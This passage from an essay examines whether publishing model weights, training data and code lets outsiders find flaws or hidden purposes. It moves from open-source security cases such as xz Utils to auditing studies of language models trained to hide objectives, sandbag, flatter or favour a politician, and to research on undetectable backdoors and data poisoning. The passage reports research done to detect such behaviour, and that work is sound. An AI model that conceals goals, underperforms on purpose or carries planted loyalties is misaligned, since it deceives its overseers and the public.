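effect of publication = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the model's market share before and after publication, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the shares of a similar model that stays closed, on the same dates. If the published model grows from 2% to 5% and the closed one from 2% to 4%, publication accounts for one of the published model's three percentage points of growth.

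Kimi K3 could be a case to study, because Moonshot began selling access on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Its daily volume on Vercel's gateway tripled between launch week and the last week of the month. But use of new models often grows quickly anyway, and 11 days is very short for a comparison. Muse Spark 1.2 might be a better case, since Meta published its weights in October. For both models, researchers would have to count copies on other companies' machines as well as the developer's own service.

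Anyone measuring the effect on concentration would also have to check whose customers the published model attracted. If it mostly replaced older open models, the largest companies selling closed models would be no weaker. According to Vercel, much of Kimi K3's early use was new demand, so its growth alone doesn't show that anyone left Anthropic or OpenAI.

Even a careful comparison with closed models would miss some of publication's effect, because publication can change those models too. A closed developer can learn from published methods or cut its prices to compete with an open model. To measure this, researchers would need to see what happens when publication stops. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026, but customers could still get open models from China. If the Chinese developers also stopped publishing, researchers could see whether the closed companies raised their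 prices and whether anyone else could stop them.

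## What outsiders have found in published source code

Customers can choose a cheap open model without knowing whether it has faults. Hibbard expected many readers to find the faults in a published design, and programmers have been testing a version of that idea on open source software since the early 1990s.

### Raymond's claim about many eyes

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) gave the idea its best-known form: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In Raymond's longer version, if enough people test a program and help develop it, they will soon pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

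Raymond attaches several conditions, and he never claimed that publishing the code was enough. The people who report faults should be able to read the source code, because users who see only the symptoms tend to leave out what a programmer needs to know. They should also be interested enough in the program to use it and learn how it works. The project should release new versions often, so people don't waste time on faults that someone has already repaired. Somebody also has to deal with the reports, and Raymond says a project usually has only one to three core developers.

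His explanation is that different users stress a program in different ways. Suppose each user has a 0.5% chance of running into a certain fault in a year. With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. But a security flaw may cause no trouble in ordinary use, so only people who look for it can find it. If 20 people look, each with the same 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one finds it is under 10%, however many other users the program has.

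Raymond tested his theory on fetchmail, an email program with nearly 300 people on its testers' mailing list, and it went well. He also argued that Linux would have collapsed under its undiscovered faults if Linus's law were false. That argument is reasonable for faults that get in users' way but poor for security, since a system can run smoothly for years with a flaw that only an attacker would notice.

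### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz Utils

Three well-known cases give some idea of how this works in practice.

| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | xz Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | Log4j, which records what other programs do | xz Utils, which compresses files |
| Flaw entered the code | 31 December 2011 | 18 July 2013 | February 2024 |
| Someone reported it | 1 April 2014 | 24 November 2021 | 29 March 2024 |
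| Time in between | 2 years 3 months | 8 years 4 months | About 5 weeks |
| Who found it | Google's security team and, separately, the company Codenomicon | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud | A software engineer who was testing something else |
| Who maintained the program | 11 developers who gave their time, with one full-time employee | A group of volunteers | One unpaid volunteer, later joined by the attacker |

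Heartbleed was a flaw in an OpenSSL feature that lets two computers check that their connection still works. One computer sends a short message, states how long it is, and asks for it back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. Someone who sent the word "bird" and claimed it had 500 letters would get back "bird" and the next 496 characters in the server's memory, which might include a password. About half a million secure web servers had the flaw.

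The fix was a simple length check, so the flaw was shallow in Raymond's sense. But one of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed the new feature and missed the mistake, and nobody else reported it for two years. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, told Communications of the ACM that the important word in Raymond's saying is "enough", since visible code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it. OpenSSL had received $2,000 in donations the previous year, according to MIT Technology Review. Banks and governments relied on the program and could have paid experts to check it, but each could leave that to the others.

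The Log4Shell vulnerability came from a feature suggested by someone outside the Log4j team, who asked for a new way to look up data and supplied the code. The team reviewed and accepted it. The feature worked as its author intended, but it also allowed an attacker who could get the right text into a server's logs to take control of the server. Chen Zhaojun, whom the vulnerability database GCVE credits with the discovery, reported the vulnerability more than eight years later.

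The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) concludes that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013. The volunteers who maintained Log4j had no money for one. They told the board that automated security tests would have missed the flaw, but an extensive audit of the code might have found it.

Publication can, in principle, also help attackers. The Log4j developers worked on their repair in public, and a Chinese security company posted about the flaw the day before the official fix came out. The Cyber Safety Review Board thinks somebody may have worked out the flaw from a test version of the repair, but couldn't confirm it. Within five days, one internet company was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. The board found no sign that criminals or foreign governments had used the flaw before the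 post, so apparently they hadn't found it either, despite having the same eight years to read the code.

Somebody planted the flaw in xz Utils on purpose, whereas Heartbleed and Log4Shell were mistakes. Of the three, it is closest to what Hibbard feared, a hidden purpose in a system that affects everybody. Lasse Collin maintained the program alone and without pay. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to open source projects in 2021 and offered code for xz Utils the next year. Several people who had never appeared on the project's mailing list then complained that Collin was too slow, according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024). The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan gradually won the other developers' trust and became co-maintainer. Tan later used that position to add a back door, a concealed way into other people's computers. *Timeline of the xz open source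 attack* describes this as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open source software.

The engineer Andres Freund found the back door in xz Utils after noticing that logins on his test machine were using too much processing power and a debugging tool was reporting errors. He measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz Utils and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to the planted code and published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), where he says he isn't a security researcher. One part of the back door was only in the packaged files that Linux distributors download, so even a careful reader of the public repository wouldn't have seen all of it.

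Supporters of openness can fairly claim this as a success. Freund had no connection with the project, but he could trace a strange symptom into other people's code without asking permission. With a closed program, he could have reported the slow logins and waited for an answer. Another programmer isolated the planted code and a third wrote a script to detect it, which is the division of labour that Torvalds described. The affected versions had mostly reached only test releases of Linux.

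But nobody found the back door by reading the code, and Freund might have noticed nothing if Tan's code had run faster. Openness had also let Tan become a maintainer anonymously. A company can hire a dishonest programmer too, but it would usually want to know who that person was.

### How long flaws survive

Famous cases aren't a fair sample. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 security flaws from 11 open source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. Because it is harder to see when a flaw began than when it was repaired, the researchers estimated each start date by taking a weighted average of the dates when programmers had last changed the lines around the repair. They tested this method on 1,171 flaws whose origins were known. Its estimates of how long a flaw had existed were often wrong by years for a single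 flaw but only 117 days too long on average, so they used the method only for averages.

Flaws stayed in the code for an average of 1,501 days, or about four years, and half lasted more than 1,078 days. The average was about two years for Chromium, the browser on which Google builds Chrome, nearly five for Linux, and seven for OpenSSL. Heartbleed, the standard example of a flaw that readers failed to notice, was therefore found fairly quickly for a flaw in OpenSSL.

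*The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* examined another 3,663 flaws and found that half went unrepaired for more than a year. A typical flaw resulted from at least four separate changes to the code, so a reviewer could approve each change and still miss the flaw.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution. The fraction of flaws that are still in the code after *t* years is roughly

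e^(−*t*/4.1)

where 4.1 is the average lifetime in years. After ten years, about 9% remain. With a curve like this, programmers remove about 22% of the surviving flaws each year, and a flaw that has already escaped notice for eight years is no likelier to be found in the ninth than a new one is in its first. It is therefore risky to assume that old public code must be safe because so many people have had the chance to read it.

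These figures probably overstate how well readers find flaws, because they cover only flaws that somebody eventually found. But they can't show how much worse things would have been if outsiders had been unable to read the code.

Some evidence suggests that long scrutiny improves a program. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 22 years of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system, and nine years of flaws in Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, even though today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Raymond would expect this if readers were gradually running out of flaws to find. People could also have been losing interest in looking, which Alexopoulos and colleagues raise as a possible explanation for falling discovery rates in general.

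### Why comparisons with closed software are hard

Comparing the number of known flaws in open and closed programs doesn't show which are safer, because the count depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose an open program has 120 flaws and outsiders have found 100 of them, while a closed program has 400 and outsiders have found 40. Judged by known flaws, the closed program looks more than twice as safe, even though it has more than three times as many flaws in total.

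Lifetimes are a better measure, but outsiders need a program's full history to calculate them, and owners of closed programs keep that history private. These owners can also fix flaws without telling anyone, which Alexopoulos and colleagues note is more common with proprietary software.

Even with complete data, it would be hard to isolate the effect of openness. Among open programs, Firefox has nearly ten times as many flaws for its size as OpenBSD, and flaws in tcpdump, a tool for examining network traffic, last four times as long as those in Chromium. If open programs differ this much, comparing one open browser with one closed browser would reveal very little about the effect of publication. Money may matter more than openness. Chromium has Google's engineers, while OpenSSL had one full-time employee, but Chromium's code is also newer, and flaws tend to last longer in older code.

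### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Readers usually study source code, but computers run a file that a program called a compiler produces from it. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly added a back door to other programs and to new versions of itself, even though their source code showed no sign of this.

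Reproducible builds partly solve the problem of checking that an official program file matches its published source code. Two people who compile the same source code usually get slightly different files, because compilers and packaging tools record details such as the time and folder names. A project with reproducible builds removes these differences and publishes the exact tools and settings it used. Anyone can then compile the source code and check whether the result matches the official file bit for bit. If independent groups all get the official file, the project can't have added anything extra to it on its own machines.

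The method shows only that the file came from that source code. If the source code contains a back door, everyone will reproduce it. This could have happened with xz Utils, where everyone who started from the packaged files would have produced the same tampered program. Identical results also prove nothing if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, but people can guard against this by using compilers from different makers.

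These checks also depend on having the finished file, which people who use a program over the internet never receive.

### The recommendation code of Twitter and X

Twitter's users are in this position. On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought it, Twitter published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" page. The code first picks about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then estimates how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways, and the program combines these probabilities into a score. With a few terms left out, the formula in April 2023 was

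score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + 13.5 × P(reply) + 75 × P(reply that the author responds to) − 369 × P(report)

Twitter's ranking system gave a post 0.5 points if the user was certain to like it, and 0.75 points for a 1% chance that the user would reply and the author would respond. Anyone could learn from this that the system, which influences what millions of people read, rewarded conversation far more than approval.

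The release left out the neural network's trained weights and the data used to train them, so nobody could work out the probabilities for an actual post. Twitter also withheld its advertising code and parts of its moderation code. Outsiders could learn how the system was organised, but they couldn't run it to see whose posts it favoured.

Readers of Twitter's published code soon found that it labeled posts according to whether the author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and the company removed them from the public code the same day. Narrow searches like this work well on source code, and this one embarrassed the company within hours. But readers could not check the engineers' explanation or confirm that Twitter had also removed the labels from its own servers.

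X, formerly Twitter, published the code of a new system in January 2026. It uses a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's AI company, and its developers said they had removed every hand-made feature from the ranking. The model had learned much of what programmers once wrote as rules. The program still adds up weighted probabilities, but in the first version of the new release, X withheld the numbers in the formula as well as the full model's trained weights. Readers of the 2023 code could see that an answered reply counted as much as 150 likes.

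### AI systems as readers

If too few people read published code for Raymond's law to hold, AI systems could do the reading. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this in a two-year contest. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about.

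General-purpose models then got better at the same work. In February 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open source software. In two weeks of examining Firefox, the model found 22 flaws, 14 of which Mozilla rated as highly severe. In April, Anthropic announced that a stronger model, Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Anthropic sells these models and chose which results to publish, but Mozilla had to repair the Firefox flaws and had no reason to invent them. The OpenBSD flaw is perhaps the strongest evidence, because the project is famous for checking its own code and people had been reading that code since the 1990s.

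These results strengthen Raymond's case more than anything else in the past decade. They also depend partly on publication, since outsiders could run the models on Firefox's and OpenBSD's code only because both projects publish it. The owner of a closed program can use the same tools on it, but nobody else can check whether the owner did so or fixed what the tools found.

Someone still has to read the reports and repair the flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in early 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. If a model finds 50 flaws in a project with one full-time developer, the project still has only one full-time developer to repair them. Attackers can use the same models, and they need only one unrepaired flaw.

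### Why a defect is easier to find than a bias

An automated tool needs a way to confirm that it has found a defect. This is easy for a flaw like Heartbleed, because a program should never send out memory that nobody requested. In DARPA's contest, a system could prove a flaw by supplying an input that made the program fail, and the organisers only had to run that input to check. Because a computer can check guesses overnight, a tool can still be useful if only ten of its 1,000 guesses are right.

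Nobody has a test like this for whose interests a system serves. Twitter may have given 75 points to an answered reply because people enjoy conversations, or because people who are arguing stay longer and see more advertisements. The line of code would be the same either way. To tell which, someone would need the company's internal messages, evidence of what the feed did to its users, and some view of what a good feed would be. Someone could use an AI model to interpret the line, but running the program wouldn't show whether the interpretation is right.

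People can put part of the question in a form that software can check. If a law required a recommendation system to treat all authors alike, a tool could search the code for places that single out an author. In 2023, such a tool would have found the label for Musk immediately, though an investigator would still have had to find out how the company used the label. A code search would also miss any preference that X's 2026 model had learned in training.

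## What outsiders can learn from published model weights

If X also published its model's trained weights, outsiders could test for a learned preference by running the same post through the model under two authors' names and comparing the scores. If the post scored higher under one name, they would know that the model favoured that author, but they would need the training data to find out whether users had really favoured that author too.

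### Four levels of access

| What outsiders have | Questions they can answer |
|---|---|
| Answers only, from a hosted service | What does the service do today when someone asks it this? |
| Weights | Does the model do the same without the company's instructions and filters? What can it do after further training? Which internal patterns go with a behaviour? |
| Weights and training data | Had the model seen this text before? Does the data contain examples that would teach it to favour someone? |
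| The full recipe, including code, settings and checkpoints | At what stage did a behaviour appear? Would it have appeared without a certain part of the data? |

Suppose a customer suspects a chatbot of favouring one car maker. If she can see only its answers, she can ask for advice 1,000 times and count the recommendations. This may show a bias, but she can't tell whether it comes from the model or from hidden instructions, and the company can change either at any time. With the weights, she can repeat the test on a fixed copy without the instructions. With the training data, she can look for sponsored reviews that might have caused the preference. With the full training recipe and enough money, she can train the model again without those reviews and see whether the preference disappears.

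Her case is fairly easy because she already knows what to test. Supporters of openness also hope that outsiders will find purposes nobody suspected. Researchers test how realistic this is by planting a behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it.

### The search for a hidden objective

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). It involves reward models, which score another model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and the model being trained can earn high scores by exploiting those mistakes.

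Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained a language model on documents that described the mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this objective.

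Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included studying the model's internal activity, trying unusual prompts and searching the training data.

This result suggests that access matters, but one failed team is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a 25% chance it would be the team with the least access. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because each team had both or neither.

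AI agents can play the same game many times, since a fresh copy doesn't remember the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. It developed the agents on this same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

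The data search was probably easier than it would be in a real case. The training documents described the reward models' mistakes in plain English, so anyone who found them would learn a lot about the objective. A company that wanted to hide a loyalty in a model could train it on examples of loyal behaviour without ever writing an explanation.

### How often later audits succeeded

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planting a behaviour, using 56 models made from Meta's Llama 3.3. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. Further training made all of them less likely to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each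 set of tools, and each examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose first words the investigator's tool had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
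| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only the text that the model produces. Weights can still help an investigator who studies only this text, because anyone with the weights can write the first words of an answer or prompt the model outside the chat format. A company's customers can do these things only if the company allows it.

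One group of models, for example, gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting with the models, and none of the tools for looking inside them helped. But when it had the models write the user's messages, they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the models trained to hide it by the weaker of two methods.

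Tools that look inside a model did less well on average. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points, partly because the investigator followed false leads from noisy results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports partly similar results. Internal evidence consistently beat simply asking the model, but was less successful than some unusual prompts.

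The models that were hardest to investigate had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. The investigator identified their behaviour in only 22.2% of runs, averaged over all the tools. A developer with something to hide would presumably choose this kind of training. However, Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a more capable one might do better with the same tools.

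Concealment can also make a model look less capable than it is, so that a regulator approves a dangerous model as harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which scored below their real ability on certain tests. Another team had 160 hours to find those two and could examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and the ability to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

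Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of models that were hiding their ability. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. People with the weights may therefore be able to find out what a model can do without finding out whether anyone tried to hide it.

In the experiment closest to a hidden loyalty, Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Five auditing methods that used only the models' text found nothing until the auditors knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best method succeeded in only 17% of 30 attempts. The study didn't test whether looking inside the models would have helped.

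Better tools might raise all these success rates, but there is a limit to what they can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a trainer can hide behaviour in any classifier from people who see only its answers, and in certain simple kinds of model even from people who have the weights and training data. Later proofs cover some deeper networks, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) say in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the constructions that extend to language models are far from practical.

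### Breaking a model's activity into features

While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, but the activations change. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the network uses the same numbers to represent many things at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations. For each list *h*, the autoencoder chooses a strength *f* for every feature, which is zero for most of them. It then multiplies each feature's pattern *d* by its strength and adds up the results:

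*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Training adjusts the patterns and the way the autoencoder chooses the strengths, to make this quantity as small as possible:

(distance between *h* and *ĥ*)² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises long explanations, and the researchers choose λ to set how heavily it counts.

Suppose the model has only two activations, (3, 4). One feature has the pattern (1, 0), another (0, 1) and a third (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. Both options reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and researchers usually look for many more features than that.

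The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so researchers or another AI model collect the texts in which a feature is strongest and guess what those texts have in common. If they are all about mineral water, the feature is probably related to it, but this doesn't establish how the feature affects the model's answers. To test that, researchers can strengthen or weaken the feature and see whether the answers change.

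In one part of *AuditBench*, the target models were secretly hostile to AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder surfaced features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and exposed the hostility. But three other tools each worked in 14 or 15 runs, and over all 56 models, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit.

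A newer variation gave cleaner results on two families of open models, Mistral and Qwen. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted objectives in models, such as advertising an invented dessert, Lunaria Mousse. They removed the part of the activations that features from a set of reference models could explain, then split the rest into new features. They ranked the new features by how strongly each distinguished the suspicious texts from harmless ones, and the feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs.

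However, the model was already advertising the dessert in the analysed texts, so anyone who read them would have seen the product's name. The method could save time for someone who has a million transcripts and doesn't know what to look for, but it hasn't been shown to find an objective before the model acts on it.

Outsiders can study published models without the developer's help. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, an unreviewed forum post, describes a study that used only public models, data and tools to examine one of Anthropic's auditing-game models. The study found features that differed consistently depending on whether the model concealed its objective or admitted to it. The analysis covered one layer and didn't test whether the features caused the concealment.

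Some newer tools describe activations in words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in a natural-language autoencoder, one language model turns the activations into a written description and a second reconstructs the activations from it. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain useful information, but it may not be accurate in every detail. The description "a complaint about a French hotel" might lead to a fairly good reconstruction even if the hotel was Italian.

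*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that this weakness comes from the training objective, so a larger model wouldn't remove it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that training these tools for longer could make them worse at some auditing tasks. Such tools already exist for several open models, but for now an investigator should treat their descriptions as leads to check.

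### What the training data adds

A model's activations may show that it favours a car maker, but not who supplied the sponsored reviews in its training data. Outsiders can look for such sources in the training data of the Olmo models. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, their developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes all of that data, along with the code, checkpoints and training logs.

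*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data for passages that also appear in a model's answer. For one Olmo 2 model, the data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading all of it for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index built in advance.

The index works roughly like a list of every position in the training text, in alphabetical order of the words that follow. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks which half would contain the phrase, and ignores the other. Repeating this step 43 times is enough to search 4.6 trillion positions, because 2⁴³ is about 8.8 trillion. The tool finds the longest matching passages, keeps those with the most unusual wording, and shows the user documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

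When Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data. The user could open the original web page and judge whether it was reliable. For a math competition problem, the tool found a line of the model's calculation in the post-training data.

Ai2 (2025) says the tool enables "a new level of transparency and trust", but Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. It wrongly wrote that he worked at Anthropic, and the tool returned documents that shared stock phrases with the answer but had nothing to do with him. A model can combine what it learned from many documents into a false sentence that appears in none of them, so the tool may find nothing useful when an explanation is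 most needed.

Exact matching is also easy to disrupt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool was poor at tracing longer code snippets once someone had renamed the variables. If a developer taught a model to favour a sponsor through 10,000 differently worded examples, there might be no phrase to match.

Open data is better at showing whether a model was trained on particular material. If a model does well on a mathematics test, researchers can search its training data for the questions. Willison quotes Ai2's Nathan Lambert, who says that doubts about whether models were trained on test questions have plagued research on Qwen models. Their weights are public, but outsiders can't search their training data.

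People can also search training data for planted examples. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate random samples of their training data for anything worrying. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common. Audits of the models' answers had found nothing when the auditors weren't told the politician's name, so in this case the data was clearly more useful than the answers.

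The 250 malicious documents that can be enough to plant a trigger are much harder to find. In Olmo 2's training data, they would be about one document in 12.7 million, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss them. An AI model could read the whole collection for about $460,000, at 10 cents per million tokens. If it wrongly flagged one document in 10,000, someone would have to check more than 300,000 harmless ones. At a minute each, that would take one person about two and a half working years, a lot for a volunteer but manageable for a government.

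This search works only if the planted documents look suspicious. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which a model picked up behaviour from data that looked harmless.

### What the full recipe adds

Checkpoints can narrow the search for the training data behind a behaviour. Suppose a developer publishes 64 of them, and a behaviour appears at some point and then stays. An investigator can test one in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. About six tests are enough to find when the behaviour appeared. The investigator can then concentrate on the data the model was learning from at that time.

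More developers are publishing what this requires. The Swiss model that Mozilla's Krikorian mentioned is Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release that includes all the training datasets and a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model whose makers released similar materials so that others could reproduce and audit every stage.

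Showing that particular data caused a behaviour requires training the model again without that data. A university may be able to afford this for a small model, or for a short stage of post-training. Repeating a large model's pre-training costs far more. A single comparison may also be inconclusive, because two training runs can differ by chance.

Chance differences also make it hard to check whether the developer published the real recipe. A dishonest developer could leave the 250 malicious documents out of the published data, so nobody searching it would find them. Reproducible builds can settle this question for ordinary software. But two training runs from the same recipe usually produce different weights, partly because computers round numbers differently when they do the arithmetic in a different order, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the developer lied.

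Publishing everything about a model doesn't seem to make it much worse. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter base model came within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and programming. But Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, and the prominent releases in Mozilla's sample all lacked a full data recipe. The models outsiders can study most thoroughly are not the ones most likely to give somebody dangerous power.

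### What owners know that outsiders don't

The owners of closed models don't fully understand them either. Anthropic can't simply read from a model's weights whether an audit caught everything, so it tests its audit methods on models with planted faults. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported that a person working with an AI agent had caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without wrongly flagging two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but nobody had trained the three models to hide what they were doing.

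Publication can therefore narrow the gap between what outsiders and the owner know about a model, even if outsiders still know little. Suppose there are 100 important facts about the model. The owner knows 30 of them, and outsiders know five of those 30. If outsiders learn another 15 of the owner's facts from publication, the gap shrinks from 25 facts to 10, but 70 are still unknown to everyone.

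For concentrated control, the gap between what the owner knows and what outsiders know may matter more than the total. An owner can't plan to exploit a behaviour it doesn't know about, so the 70 unknown facts mainly create a risk of accidents, which could hurt the owner too. But a planted loyalty would be one of the ten facts that only the owner knows. The auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment made no progress until they knew which politician the model favoured, which a disloyal owner would know from the start.

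"The owner" may also be only a few people in a large company. If a chief executive and two engineers planted a hidden loyalty in the model, the company's own safety staff would have to look for it much as outsiders do. Publishing the weights would let many more people help them search, including some the chief executive couldn't fire.

The company would still have evidence that isn't in the weights. Its training records may show who added which data and why. It also sees how people use the model. If a service has 10 million conversations a day, a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations will appear about ten times a day, while an outsider who runs 10,000 tests has only a 1% chance of seeing it.

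The company can also compare the published model with versions it never released. Sheshadri and colleagues describe earlier research in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the company also publishes the version from before fine-tuning.

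Outsiders can't assume that what they learn from published weights applies to the hosted service of the same name. The company may add instructions and filters, switch to newer weights without telling anyone, or run a compressed copy, which can behave differently, as the compressed R1 1776 did. Outsiders can send the same questions to the service and to their own copy, and they will probably notice if the company has replaced the model for everyone. But if the service uses a different model for one request in 1,000, someone who sends 100 questions has less than a 10% chance of reaching it. If it uses the different model only for a certain judge or journalist, nobody else's questions will reach it.
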